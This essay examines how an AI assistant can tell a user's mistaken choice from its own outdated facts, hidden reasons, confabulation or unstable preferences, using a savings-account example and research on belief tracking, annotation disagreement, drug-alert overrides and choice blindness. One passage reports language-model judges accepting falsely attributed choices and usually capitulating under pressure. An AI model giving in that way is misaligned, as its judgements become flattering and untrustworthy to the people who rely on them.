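
This matters because the saver may be the only person who can tell the assistant that its records are out of date. Under our priors, the assistant has the facts wrong for 150 of every 1,000 savers. Suppose 60% of those 150 would mention the real terms if the assistant asked for their reasons, but only 30% would if it first told them that no lock-up exists. The assistant would then discover 90 of its errors by asking first and 45 by telling first.

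Once an assistant has given its verdict, it can't find out what the saver would have said without it. Asking first delays the assistant's information only by a moment, which costs the saver almost nothing when the interest at stake is £50 a month. If the saver needs a fact to answer, the assistant can phrase it as a supposition, as in the question about withdrawing on any day.

The assistant shouldn't withhold information so that it can ask first. If the saver asks whether the 4% account locks money away, the assistant should say what its records show and how old they are. If the 4% offer closes tonight, the assistant should tell the saver at once and treat whatever they say afterwards as weaker evidence of why they had stayed.

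## Working out who is wrong: the person or the assistant

Suppose the saver explains, "The new bank would hold my money for a year." The assistant's records list the 4% account as easy access, so either the saver or the assistant has the facts wrong. The explanation alone doesn't show which. It leaves the saver's error four times as likely as the assistant's, as in the previous section's Bayesian update.

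The saver disputes the records that list the account as easy access, so those records can't settle whether the saver is mistaken. A stated reason usually contains one factual claim, like the saver's about the account, and the assistant has to check it before deciding who is wrong.

### Checking the disputed fact

1. Restate the reason, keeping close to the saver's words: "You might need the money within the year, and you expect that the new bank wouldn't release it. Have I understood that?"
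2. Isolate the factual claim. Either the new bank refuses withdrawals in the first year or it doesn't. Wanting to be able to withdraw is an aim, and no document could prove it false.
3. Check the claim against a source that is independent of the assistant's first judgement.
4. Ask whether the choice would change if the claim were false: "Suppose you could withdraw on any day. Would you move the money then?"
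5. Assign the case to one of the five explanations, or leave it open.

The third step is easy to do badly. If the "easy access" entry came from a comparison website in March, a second website that uses the same data will repeat the entry whether or not it is true, so the ratio stays at 4 to 1. Asking the same language model again has a similar problem. The bank's current terms are a much better source. Suppose the assistant finds the right document and reads it correctly 98% of the time. If it finds a lock-up, the probability that its own facts were wrong rises from 0.19 to 0.92. If it finds none, the probability that the saver has a false belief rises from 0.75 to 0.92.

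The fourth step is needed because people can say false things that have nothing to do with their choice. The table shows how the two results combine for some of the reasons a saver might give.

| Claim in the saver's reason | Result of the check | Would the saver move the money if the claim were false? | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The new bank would hold the money for a year | False | Yes | False belief |
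| The new bank would hold the money for a year | False | No | Still open, because something else keeps the money there |
| The new bank would hold the money for a year | True | Yes | Error in the assistant's world model |
| The loan terms forbid a withdrawal | True | Yes | Hidden constraint |
| The money moved last month | False | Yes | Slip |
| The present bank lends only in the saver's town | True | Yes | Unusual preference |

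The saver in the last row could also be mistaken. If a national group bought the local bank two years ago, the saver still has the unusual preference, but it no longer gives them a reason to stay. They would be relying on a false belief that the bank is locally owned, even though they talked only about loyalty.

Some claims can't be checked. The saver might say that a cousin waited months to get money out of the new bank. The assistant should then keep its probabilities unchanged and leave the money where it is.

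### The savings example, both ways

Suppose first that the saver is right about the terms. The bank withdrew its easy-access account in May and now uses the same name for one that allows no withdrawals for twelve months. The saver says they would move the money if they could withdraw it on any day. The assistant's world model is wrong, so it should correct its record and tell the saver that it had the wrong terms. It should also recheck its judgments of other customers that relied on that record, since the outdated entry makes everyone who turned the account down look mistaken.

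Since the lock-up is real, the saver's decision not to switch suggests that access to the money is worth more than £600 a year to them. The assistant can use this when it next compares accounts.

Now suppose the saver is wrong, because the terms allow withdrawals on any day without a charge, and the saver has said that this would be enough to make them move. Their choice then depends on a false belief. The assistant should show them the clause and its date and let them decide again. If the saver had said they would stay anyway, the assistant would have no grounds for calling the choice a mistake, even though the belief would still be false.

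### When the two of them mean different things

A third possibility is that the saver and the assistant understand the same claim differently. Suppose the terms allow withdrawals on any day, but only through an app, and the saver does all their banking in cash at a counter. "I couldn't get at my money" is then true as the saver meant it but false as the assistant understood it. An assistant that doesn't first restate the saver's claim will check a different claim and wrongly report that the saver is mistaken.

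Psychologists have long argued over a case like this. In the Linda problem, which Tversky and Kahneman published in 1983, people read about Linda, a bright, outspoken woman who studied philosophy and cared about social justice, and then rank statements about her by probability. Most rank "Linda is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement" above "Linda is a bank teller". The longer statement can't be more probable, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. The ranking became a standard example of human irrationality.

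In *The 'Conjunction Fallacy' Revisited*, Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1999) asked people what they had taken the question to mean. Eighteen students in Munich ranked the statements, and 15 broke the conjunction rule. The students then explained the task to an imaginary person who didn't know the word "probability". Only 7 of their 39 paraphrases were mathematical, and the most common was "possibility". Of the 15 students who broke the rule, 12 gave no mathematical meaning. Hertwig and Gigerenzer argue that a non-mathematical reading is sensible because listeners assume that what they hear is relevant, and the description of Linda would be irrelevant to a purely mathematical question.

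In further studies, they changed the question to favour the mathematical reading.

| Version of the question | People who broke the rule |
|---|---|
| Rank the statements by probability | 21 of 24 (88%) |
| Say how typical Linda is of each group, then rank by probability | 13 of 22 (59%) |
| Estimate the probability for one woman picked from 200 like Linda | 16 of 24 (67%) |
| Estimate how many of 200 women like Linda fit each statement | 3 of 23 (13%) |

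An earlier group of 20 who estimated how many women fitted each statement made no errors at all.

The paraphrases are weaker evidence than these changes. Participants gave them after ranking the statements, so some may have chosen a meaning that made their ranking look reasonable. A different reading explains some of the supposed errors, but probably not all of them. Hertwig and Gigerenzer attribute about 30 percentage points of the difference between the probability and frequency versions to people estimating instead of ranking. They also report that when Tversky and Kahneman asked people to bet on Linda, without using the word "probability", 56% still broke the rule, compared with 89% in the standard version. Hertwig, Benz and Krauss (2008) later studied the problem's other ambiguous word, "and", in *The conjunction fallacy and the many meanings of and*.

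An assistant can follow the fourth version of the question and ask about something people can count. If it asks "Is the new account easy access?", the saver may understand "easy access" differently from the bank. There is much less room for misunderstanding if it asks "If you asked for £5,000 on a Monday, how would you get it, and when?"

### Correcting a belief without acknowledging it

Language models have had trouble restating a person's reason when it includes something false. Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2024), in *Belief in the Machine*, built a test containing questions of the form "I believe that p. Do I believe that p?" The answer is yes even when p is false. According to Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), which summarises the journal version of the study, the researchers put 13,000 questions to 24 models. Models from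 GPT-4o (May 2024) onwards were on average 34.3% less likely to acknowledge a false first-person belief than a true one, and older models were 38.6% less likely. The models tended to correct the fact instead of acknowledging that the speaker believed it.

The newer models had much less trouble with other people's beliefs. When the sentence began "Mary believes that", their accuracy fell by only 1.6%, compared with 15.5% for older models. So they could generally represent a false belief, but often failed to when it belonged to the person they were talking to. A savings assistant with this fault would answer the saver's reason with "Actually, the account allows withdrawals at any time", and might never record that the saver believes otherwise.

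The assistant's correction may also be wrong. Suzgun and colleagues give an example in which the model's facts about Geoffrey Hinton's Nobel Prize were out of date. A saver who has read the new terms, like a user who has read this week's news, may have newer information than the model.

Still, "I believe that p. Do I believe that p?" is an odd thing to ask. Nobody needs help with the literal question, so a model could reasonably take it as a request to check p. As in the Linda problem, a reasonable reading of the question would then lead to the supposedly wrong answer. *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase* (2026) gives this some support, finding that the result depends on the wording. But it also reports that deployed models often fact-check a user's incorrect claim and fail to acknowledge the belief, so odd test questions can't be the whole explanation.

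Recent models have become much better at tracking what other people know. *Frontier models still lag behind humans at robust belief* reruns a 2023 test in which people join and leave a conversation and the model has to work out who knows what. In 2023, GPT-4 answered every question correctly in 12.3% of scenarios. GPT-5.5 now does so in 67.4%, compared with 87.5% for people in the original study. The comparison is approximate because the rerun used only a fifth of the scenarios and had a language model grade the answers. The test also concerns third parties' beliefs, which weren't the main difficulty in Suzgun's study.

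One answer marked wrong in the rerun may not be a mistake. Elena hears about Collin's New Year tradition and leaves. Nina then arrives, and Collin greets her as Elena. According to the answer key, Collin believes Nina doesn't know about the tradition. The model answered that Collin thinks she does, because he has apparently mistaken her for Elena. That answer seems at least as good, and nobody would have noticed this from the score alone.

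### Separating errors from legitimate disagreement

Many choices involve judgement as well as facts, so there may be no document to check. People who label data for machine learning often face this problem. When two of them label the same sentence differently, one may have made a mistake, or both labels may be reasonable. *VARIERR NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) provides the clearest test of whether reasons can distinguish these cases.

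The task was natural language inference, in which a person reads two sentences and decides whether the first makes the second true (entailment), false (contradiction) or neither (neutral). Four trained annotators labelled 500 pairs of sentences. They could give a pair more than one label but had to write a one-sentence explanation for each label, which produced 1,933 explanations. At least a month later, the same four people saw all the explanations, including their own, without names and judged whether each one made sense for its label, which produced 7,732 judgments.

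A label counts as an error if none of the people who gave it still accepts their own explanation for it. The test is therefore the annotator's own considered view, much as whether a saver has made a mistake depends on the saver's own aims.

For example, one pair of sentences was about newspaper inserts. The first suggested that they might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents each, and the second that they can cost as much as $5. One annotator chose entailment, with the explanation "5 dollars for a piece of newspaper". All four annotators, including the one who wrote it, later rejected this explanation, so it was probably a slip. Two others chose neutral because the text gives only the lowest price, and everyone accepted that. The fourth chose contradiction because the text mentions cents, not dollars, but later withdrew this explanation, although two of the other three accepted it.

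Across the 500 pairs, the annotators gave 878 different labels, and 129 of these (15%) failed. The failure rate was 25% for contradiction and 20% for entailment, but only 6% for neutral. After the researchers removed the failed labels, the average fell from 1.76 labels per pair to 1.50. Most of the disagreement was therefore not error, at least by the annotators' own standard.

Much of the disagreement in the data that teaches assistants what people prefer may not be error. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites an analysis of two preference datasets in which over 30% of examples contained disagreement. Pure annotation error accounted for fewer than a quarter of those cases.

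Weber-Genzel and colleagues then tested whether automatic methods could find the 129 failed labels. Each method ranked all 878 labels from most to least suspicious. Average precision measures how close the real errors are to the top of the list, with 100 as a perfect score.

| How the labels were ranked | Used the explanations? | Average precision | Real errors in the top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | No | 14.7 | 15 |
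| Datamaps, the best conventional detector | No | 22.8 | 24 |
| GPT-4's rating of the explanations | Yes | 31.3 | 46 |
| Votes from 100 crowd workers | No | 32.5 | 35 |
| Votes from the four annotators | No | 40.8 | 42 |
| Approval by the other three annotators | Yes | 46.5 | 47 |

Datamaps trains a small model on the labels and flags as suspicious those to which the model keeps assigning a low probability. GPT-4 did much better than Datamaps, but GPT-3.5 scored only 17.6 with the same explanations, so having people's reasons isn't enough if the model can't judge them. Both GPT models are old, and a current one might do better.

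The highest score, 50.4, came from ranking labels by the four annotators' votes and breaking ties with Datamaps, without using any explanations. Explanations were essential for defining an error in this study, but they weren't clearly the best way to predict one. Even the best method in the table was wrong about more than half of its top 100. An assistant that told everyone in such a top 100 that they had made a mistake would be wrong more often than right, so it would be safer to use the ranking to decide whom to ask for their reasons.

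### Letting a model write the reasons

Collecting the explanations took each annotator about 26 hours, and judging them took another 15. *EVADE* (Zuo, Plank and Peng, 2025) tried to save that time by using language models for both tasks. Four models from the Llama and Qwen families wrote explanations for every label they could justify, then scored each explanation from 0 to 1. A label failed if all of its explanations scored below a threshold.

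Three of the four models explained all three labels for practically every pair of sentences. The scores were also generous when a model was given one explanation at a time. The larger Llama model's average was 0.85, but it fell to 0.65 when the model was given all of its own explanations for the same pair together. The best average precision was 26.8, from the larger Llama model when it was given the explanations from all four models. That beats Datamaps but is well below the human annotators' 46.5.

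Zuo and colleagues find a second test more encouraging. They removed suspected errors from the human labels, trained two small models on the rest, and compared the models' predictions with the votes of 100 crowd workers. Removing the labels that the annotators themselves had withdrawn lowered F1, an accuracy measure, from 0.58 to 0.55 for one model and from 0.62 to 0.61 for the other. Removing the labels that the larger Llama model rejected raised F1 to 0.61 and 0.68. But on a second measure, which compares the predicted shares of votes with the real ones, this did slightly worse than leaving the suspected errors in. Crowd workers also make mistakes, so a model that matches their votes more closely hasn't necessarily learned from cleaner data.

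A language model could easily write equally good reasons for keeping the savings account at 1% and for leaving it. These reasons can help the assistant decide what to ask, but they aren't evidence of what this saver thinks. If the assistant finds a flaw in a reason it wrote itself, that doesn't show that the saver's reasoning is flawed.

### Same facts, different verdicts

People can also agree about the facts and still reach different conclusions. *Agree, Disagree, Explain* (Hong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) sorts the VariErr explanations into eight kinds of reasoning, such as relying on general knowledge or noticing that the text doesn't mention something. It does the same for the explanations collected for *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI* (Jiang, Tan and de Marneffe, 2023), which found that people sometimes choose the same label for different reasons.

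Annotators can also give the same reason but choose different labels. Two may both point out that the first sentence leaves something out, yet one chooses neutral and the other contradiction because they disagree about how much the omission matters. In Jiang's data, the overlap in annotators' kinds of reasoning, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.60 when four annotators split evenly between two labels and 0.62 when all four chose the same label. The gap was larger in the VariErr data (0.56 and 0.76), so it varies with the dataset.

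Hong and colleagues also found personal habits in how annotators explain their choices. In Jiang's data, one annotator drew on background knowledge in 54% of explanations and another in 16%. An assistant that compared each person's reasoning with the average could easily mistake a habit for an error.

Suppose two savers both know that withdrawals from the 4% account take three working days. One moves the money and the other doesn't. Neither has a false belief to correct, and the assistant couldn't look up which of them is right. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) tries to detect this situation statistically by testing whether the answers to a labelling task behave as if there were one shared truth or several individual ones, and applies the test to the VariErr data. In the savings case, we can usually tell without statistics, because the withdrawal terms are the same for everyone but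 how much a three-day wait matters depends on the saver.

### What doctors say when they override a warning

For years, hospitals have been collecting reasons for apparent mistakes. When a doctor orders two drugs that may interact, the prescribing software shows a warning. The doctor can change the order or override the warning, and many systems prompt doctors who override it to give a reason.

Doctors override many software warnings about drug interactions. In one hospital covered by *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, they overrode 6,551 of 7,098, or 92%. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, reviewers examined 496 overrides in primary care, accepted about two-thirds, and judged the other 158 (32%) inappropriate. Of those 158, 45 risked a sharp fall in blood pressure and 34 risked serotonin syndrome, a dangerous drug reaction.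 Trusting either the doctor or the software by default would have caused many errors.

Both studies recorded the reasons that doctors chose from a list.

| Reason | Primary care | Hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Will monitor as recommended | 44% | 33% |
| Will adjust the dose as recommended | 17% | 27% |
| Patient has already tolerated the combination | 16% | 26% |

These reasons point to faults in the warnings themselves. A doctor who will monitor the patient "as recommended" isn't rejecting the advice. The software counts this as an override only because the order didn't change, so it may be recording disagreement where there is none. When the reason is "Patient has already tolerated the combination", the software could often have found this in the patient's prescription history before showing the warning. If the claim is true, the warning left out something relevant. The software should take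 past tolerance into account, even though it doesn't prove the combination is safe, since a patient can be fine for a year and then have a reaction.

Many other reasons contain nothing to check. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* covers more than four million overridden warnings at two Saudi hospitals. Doctors and other staff gave no reason for 38% of them. For another 43% they chose "physician approved override", which only repeats that the override happened. They typed their own reason in fewer than 0.5% of cases, and 68% of those entries were meaningless, such as "CCCC". But a few were informative, including one about a patient struggling with refills. A designer who looked only at the percentages would probably remove the text box and lose these informative entries.

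Apparent agreement can mislead as well. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* found that many doctors who had seemed to accept a warning later placed the same order again, so it counted an identical order within 48 hours as an override. Similarly, a saver who replies "You're probably right" but still hasn't moved the money a month later may not have agreed.

### Does a second judge help?

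In most of these studies, somebody has to decide who was right, and that person can be wrong too. The reviewers of the drug orders had the records but weren't treating the patient. In VariErr, 129 of the 878 labels failed when annotators judged their own work. Their colleagues would have rejected 236, but we can't say the colleagues were more accurate. It's reasonable to object that asking a peer or an expert only replaces one fallible judge with another.

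A fallible reviewer can still be useful if their errors are independent of the assistant's. Suppose the assistant has the facts wrong 15% of the time, and a reviewer who investigates separately is right 90% of the time. When the two agree, the chance that the assistant is wrong falls to about 2%. If the reviewer only reads the assistant's own records, that chance stays at 15%. Similarly, three reviewers trained on the same guidelines may be little more useful than one. When an independent reviewer disagrees with the assistant, the assistant is wrong 61% of the time, which is a good reason to look again but not enough to decide the case.

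The assistant can sometimes settle a factual disagreement with a test, without needing someone to judge it. If the saver is willing, they can open the 4% account with £100 and ask for the money back the next day. This tests directly whether the account locks money in, and doesn't depend on anyone's reading of the terms. The bank may treat £20,000 differently, so the assistant should still look for a limit on large withdrawals.

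The objection is much stronger when the dispute is about aims. A financial adviser may know far more than the saver about deposit protection and notice periods, and the assistant should listen to the adviser on both. But if the adviser thinks supporting a local bank isn't worth £600 a year, that shows what the adviser would do with the money, not that the saver has made a mistake.

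## When people cannot say why they chose

Checking whether the new bank allows withdrawals helps only if concern about withdrawals is keeping the saver from moving. The saver may say only "I don't know, I've just never wanted to move it", or may give a sensible reason that had no effect on the choice.

Four things can keep a person from explaining a choice accurately. The reason may be tacit, so it guides the choice but the person can't put it into words. The person may confabulate, which means giving an invented explanation that they believe. They may know the real reason but not share it. Or they may never have had a settled preference to explain.

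| What has happened | Savings example | How it tends to show | Wrong conclusion it invites |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reason is tacit | The saver used to work in a bank, and something about the new bank's letters bothers them | Steady choices in similar cases, with little to say about them | The saver has no reason |
| The saver confabulates | Habit keeps the money there, but the saver credits the friendly staff | A fluent reason that doesn't predict later choices | The saver would give up £600 a year for friendly staff |
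| The saver hides the reason | The saver plans to leave their partner and wants cash within reach | A short stock answer, or a different answer in private | The stock answer is true, or the saver is confused |
| There is no settled preference | The saver opened the account years ago and has never compared it with another | Answers that change with the wording or the month | The saver prefers the 1% account |

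### Plausible reasons that had no effect

In the best-known example of confabulation, described in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) asked 52 passers-by which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and virtually everyone denied that it had mattered when the interviewers asked directly.

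In another of their studies, 81 students memorised pairs of words and then named the first example of a category that came to mind. Learning "ocean-moon", for example, made a student more likely to answer "Tide" when asked for a detergent. Across eight such cues, the share of target answers doubled from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could remember the word pairs, but they almost never gave the pairs as a reason for their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mother used it.

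Nisbett and Wilson think that people answer "why" questions by working out what would plausibly cause such a choice, much as a stranger would. To test this, they had women read a job applicant's file and make four judgments about her. They varied five details about the applicant, such as whether she had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk, and asked the women how each detail had affected their judgments. Observers who never saw the file guessed what effect such details would have. The table gives correlations, where 1 is perfect agreement.

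| Judgment | Readers' reports and observers' guesses | Readers' reports and actual effects |
|---|---|---|
| Liking | 0.89 | −0.31 |
| Sympathy towards clients | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| Flexibility | 0.77 | 0.11 |
| Intelligence | 0.99 | 0.94 |

The readers were very accurate about what influenced their judgments of intelligence, where everyone knows what ought to count, but the observers were just as accurate (0.98). Neither group did well on the other three judgments. Critics later reanalysed the data, objected to the statistical tests, and found evidence that the readers did know something about their own reasoning. So this experiment alone can't show that people have no inside knowledge of why they judge as they do.

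Nisbett and Wilson also admit that they deliberately looked for situations in which people would be wrong. They expect accurate reports when the real influence is noticeable and plausible and there are few other plausible causes. "My loan forbids it" meets those conditions, but "It's the first account I see when I open the app" doesn't, so a saver probably wouldn't mention it even if it were the main reason. They expect reports to become more stereotyped with time, which is a problem when asking about an account that somebody opened nine years ago.

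None of the shoppers made a bad choice, since the stockings were all the same. Their explanations were probably wrong, but an assistant that treated this as evidence of a bad choice would have corrected people who had nothing to gain from switching.

### Explaining a choice they never made

With the stockings, researchers could see the effect of position only across the whole group, so they couldn't prove that any particular shopper had invented a reason. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) found a way to show this in individuals.

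In one experiment, researchers showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. On three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the face that the person had turned down, then asked why they had chosen it. The researchers excluded two people who saw through the trick because the experimenter had fumbled it, which left 354 swapped trials. Participants noticed 46 of these swaps (13%) at the time, and no more than 26% even when the researchers included those that came out in interviews afterwards.

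Most people who were handed the photograph they hadn't picked still explained why they had chosen it. Some reasons fitted only the face in their hand, such as liking dark hair when the woman they had picked was blonde. Other reasons fitted only the original choice, such as praise for a smile when the woman in the new photograph looked solemn. Raters who didn't know which explanations followed a swap found no difference in confidence, detail or emotion between those and the rest. An assistant therefore can't recognise confabulation by how sure the person sounds.

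Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, call the effect "choice blindness" and present it as a continuation of Nisbett and Wilson's work. Choice blindness doesn't show that people invent their reasons for ordinary choices. After a swap, people are holding a face they didn't choose, so anyone who misses the swap has no true reason to give and has to come up with something. People also have little cause to remember which of two strangers they preferred a few seconds ago.

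### The same trick with AI training data

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, repeated the trick with the kind of judgment developers use to train language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators compare two answers from a model and pick the better one, and a second model learns to predict their picks. Wu recruited 50 people online, and each compared 20 pairs of answers. After some of the choices, Wu showed one answer on a new page under the words "You selected this response as the better one" and asked for a justification. On four of the 20 trials, this was the answer the person had rejected.

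Participants pointed out the swap in 18 of 200 trials, so by this measure 91% of the swaps went undetected. Of the 50 participants, 39 pointed out none of their four swaps. Wu then sorted the justifications by which answer they described.

| Justification | Trials | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Said that this wasn't the answer they had chosen | 18 | 9% |
| Described the answer they had really chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
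| Described the swapped answer | 42 | 21% |
| Too vague to match either, such as "Good response. I like it" | 71 | 35.5% |

Only the 42 justifications of the swapped answer are clear confabulations. One participant chose an answer that linked Lucifer's title "morning star" to the planet Venus. The page then displayed the other answer, which calls Lucifer himself a planet, and the participant praised it as "specific and accurate". In the 69 cases where people described their original choice, they seem to have remembered some of it, even though they didn't object to the page.

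The 91% also includes people who may have noticed a swap without saying so. Nine participants flagged none of their swaps but described the trick in a questionnaire afterwards. Wu argues that participants weren't just doing what they thought the experimenter wanted, but some of these nine could have assumed the website was faulty and carried on. Language models did most of the sorting, and Wu acknowledges that more human checking would strengthen it.

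The study shows that a written justification is a poor check on whether a record is right. It doesn't show that 91% of labels are wrong, because nobody swaps the answers in ordinary annotation. Suppose two of the saver's accounts are mixed up in the assistant's records. If the assistant asks, "Why did you choose the fixed-term account?", it may get a good reason for something the saver never did. It should first show the saver the record and ask whether it is correct.

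Wu also tested fifteen language models, because developers sometimes use models as judges in place of people. Each model compared two answers and explained its choice, and the next message calmly told it that it had chosen the other answer. Nine models accepted the false choice in at most 1.5% of cases, and the other six did so in 4% to 33%. In a second version, the models gave their choice without reasons before the false message. Four of the fifteen then accepted the false choice significantly more often, and DeepSeek-R1 went from 1.5% to 51.7%. The abstract's figure of "over 50%" comes from that one model. Six models still detected the false choice nearly every time.

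The models did much worse under pressure. When the message described their choice correctly but said that the other answer was much better and asked them to reconsider, they usually gave in, at a median rate of 91.4% across the thirteen models for which Wu ran this test properly. The comparison with people is loose, because a model's earlier reply stayed in its context, while participants could no longer see the answer they had chosen. Most of the models are also small or fairly old. Still, a designer who tests questions on simulated savers shouldn't assume that real savers would give in as easily or catch a mix-up as often.

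### Reasons people keep to themselves

Some people who seem to be confabulating may know their reasons but be unwilling to admit them. Nisbett and Wilson concede that shoppers might have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. They raise the same doubt about Latané and Darley's experiments, in which people became less likely to help someone in distress as the number of bystanders grew. Participants insisted that the other people had made no difference. They may not have known, or not have wanted to admit, that something so trivial affected them.

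A saver who is hiding a reason will often give one that anybody would accept, such as "It's convenient". The answer may change if the assistant asks when the saver's partner can't see the screen, or offers "I'd rather not say" as an option. Finding the saver a more convenient account that pays 4% would not address the hidden reason.

The assistant shouldn't try to draw out reasons that a saver is withholding on purpose. Some of the indirect methods described below would reveal those reasons, but using them that way would override the saver's refusal to share them.

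### Were these people really unaware?

Psychologists disagree about how much these experiments prove. Ericsson and Simon, who developed methods for studying problem-solving, argued that the reliability of a verbal report depends on what the researcher asks for and when. People can usually say what they are thinking during a task, or just after a short one. They are much less reliable when asked why they did something, because they then have to work out a cause instead of reporting a thought. The researchers in the stocking and detergent experiments asked this second kind of question.

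Researchers also have to distinguish reports people give during a task from those they give afterwards. In later experiments, researchers found a lot of forgetting or invention in the reports people gave after every task tested. They concluded that researchers should check the validity of such reports each time instead of relying on theory.

Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, criticise the evidence that people are unaware of what influences them, because it depends on how well awareness was tested. If a person doesn't mention an influence, the researcher may have asked too late, too vaguely, or about the wrong thing. The stockings are an example. Nisbett and Wilson suggest that shoppers might have looked from left to right and held off on choosing the early pairs. A shopper who did this might have preferred each new pair if it seemed at least as good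 as the last, and so ended up on the right without considering position. "This one felt best" could then be an honest and fairly accurate account of what went through their mind. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) makes a related objection, that researchers have confused the causes of a decision process with the process itself.

Johansson and colleagues discuss the same weakness in their own study. They counted a swap as noticed at the time only if the person showed some sign of it, and they accept that a forced choice on every trial ("Is this the face you picked?") would probably have caught more. They do not doubt that most people would spot the swaps if they were looking for them. They argue that everyday conversation doesn't include such tests, which seems fair. Johansson also told the British Psychological Society that the interviews ruled out the possibility that people had noticed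 but were afraid to say so.

Sher and Winkielman (2014) accept the point about measuring awareness but think that Newell and Shanks understate the evidence for unconscious influences. *Better tests of consciousness are needed* adds that people can know what influenced a decision even if that knowledge wasn't conscious, or had no effect, when they decided. In *Balancing the evidential scales for the mental unconscious*, Dewey reviews a 2023 book in which Newell and Shanks argue that much of the evidence for unconscious influence doesn't replicate.

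An assistant's designer doesn't need to know which view is right. The saver's reason is useful if it predicts what they will do when the terms change and no help otherwise, whether they were conscious of it when they chose or worked it out afterwards. On either view, it is better to ask early and about something specific.

### Giving reasons can change the choice

Asking people for their reasons can also change what they want, or at least what they say they want. Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking too much*, had 49 students rate brands of strawberry jam and compared the ratings with those of experts. Students who first analysed why they felt as they did agreed less with the experts than students who didn't. In a second study, 243 students chose college courses. Some analysed their reasons, and others rated every feature of every course. Both groups' choices matched expert opinion less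 well than those of students who did neither.

Wilson and Schooler think that analysing reasons draws attention to poor criteria. A student may find it easier to comment on a jam's texture than on its taste, and then give texture too much weight. Rating every feature seems to cause a different problem by making the options look more alike.

Experts are an odd standard for jam, though, because a student who likes a brand they dislike hasn't made a mistake by the student's own standard. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) say that a change of attitude after thinking about reasons isn't harmful in itself, and that the new attitude might even be better informed. They believe the change can do harm because people often form satisfactory preferences without being asked for reasons.

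The finding also seems to conflict with that of McDonnell and colleagues, whose annotators agreed with experts more often when they had to give a reason. But those annotators copied the reason from a web page, so looking for it meant reading the page more carefully. People judging jam have no such text to consult. On this view, asking for reasons should help with the parts of a choice that depend on facts people can look up, such as withdrawal terms, and is riskier for the parts that depend on taste.

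The assistant should therefore record the saver's choice before asking about it. If the saver says, "Now that you ask, I suppose I should move it", the assistant has learned that questioning changes the saver's preference, but not that the earlier choice was a mistake.

### When there was no preference to explain

People whose stated preference shifts may not have had one before they were asked. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many of the annotations used to train AI systems don't reflect a stable preference. They draw on research into "non-attitudes", the answers people give to questions they have no opinion on. Converse (1964) found that people who answered the same political questions at different times often gave answers that were barely related. Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish non-attitudes from constructed preferences, which people put together on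 the spot from whatever seems relevant, and from answers that reflect a fault in the task, such as a rating by someone who misread the text.

Researchers looked for inconsistency in two datasets where people rate text on scales of up to 100 points. In PRISM, the same annotator's ratings of near-identical exchanges differed by at least 15 points in 136 of 683 pairs (20%). One person rated the exchange "Hello" and "Hi there! How can I help you today?" as 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In PluriHarms, where people rated how harmful requests were, one person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a similar request in different words. Among pairs of requests that the researchers considered equivalent, 17% of ratings differed by more than 30 points.

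The researchers then sorted 44 PRISM cases in which the same person had rated exactly the same text inconsistently.

| Classification | Cases |
|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 (57%) |
| Constructed preference | 14 (32%) |
| Fault in the measurement | 4 (9%) |
| Real but unsettled preference | 1 (2%) |

The researchers selected the 44 cases for being inconsistent, so the result doesn't show that 57% of all annotations are non-attitudes. They also relied on their own judgment of the content to sort the cases. They counted disagreement about a greeting as a non-attitude because a greeting gives people little to have a preference about. That is reasonable, but someone who had grown tired of cheerful chatbots might have had a real preference about the greeting.

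In PluriHarms, annotators with above-median inconsistency rated requests as 13 points less harmful on average, so they weren't just adding random noise. Removing highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of the requests. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows whether removing them would produce a better model.

In the savings account example, an assistant might mistake a preference that its question created for one the saver already had. A saver who has never thought about local banks may agree in May that supporting one matters, then choose whichever account pays the most in September. Both answers are sincere, and the assistant would be wrong to build a profile around the first or to call the saver irrational for giving the second.

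### What experts leave out

A person can have a stable and well-founded preference without being able to explain it. The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote that "we can know more than we can tell". People ride bicycles and recognise faces without being able to describe how, and skilled workers can notice fine differences that they can't name.

Nisbett and Wilson discuss a 1971 review by Slovic and Lichtenstein of studies on how accurately people, mostly clinical psychologists and stockbrokers, report what influenced their judgments. The experts judged a series of patients or shares from a set of indicators, then said how heavily they had relied on each one. Researchers calculated the weights the experts had actually used by running a regression on their judgments. Every study that allowed a comparison found serious discrepancies between the stated and actual weights.

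But in almost all of the studies there was at least some match. Nisbett and Wilson suggest that the experts were reciting rules from their training, which they did partly follow. If so, experts can explain mostly what they were formally taught, and leave out what they learned on the job. Interviewers who use cognitive task analysis, a family of methods for drawing out expert knowledge, try to get around this by taking the expert through a particular case step by step instead of asking for a general description of the work.

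Suppose our saver spent thirty years in a bank's complaints department and says that the new bank "doesn't feel right". They may be reacting to vague wording in its terms, of a kind that used to come before trouble, even if they can't name that as their reason. The assistant could show them the terms of several banks and ask which ones feel wrong. If the banks they pick consistently have poor records on complaints, their feeling about the new bank is evidence against it.

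A hunch doesn't always reflect expertise. A mechanic soon finds out whether a guess about an engine was right, but most savers choose a bank only a few times in their lives and never see how the alternative would have turned out. Their unease about a bank is still evidence of what they want, but it is weaker evidence about the bank itself.

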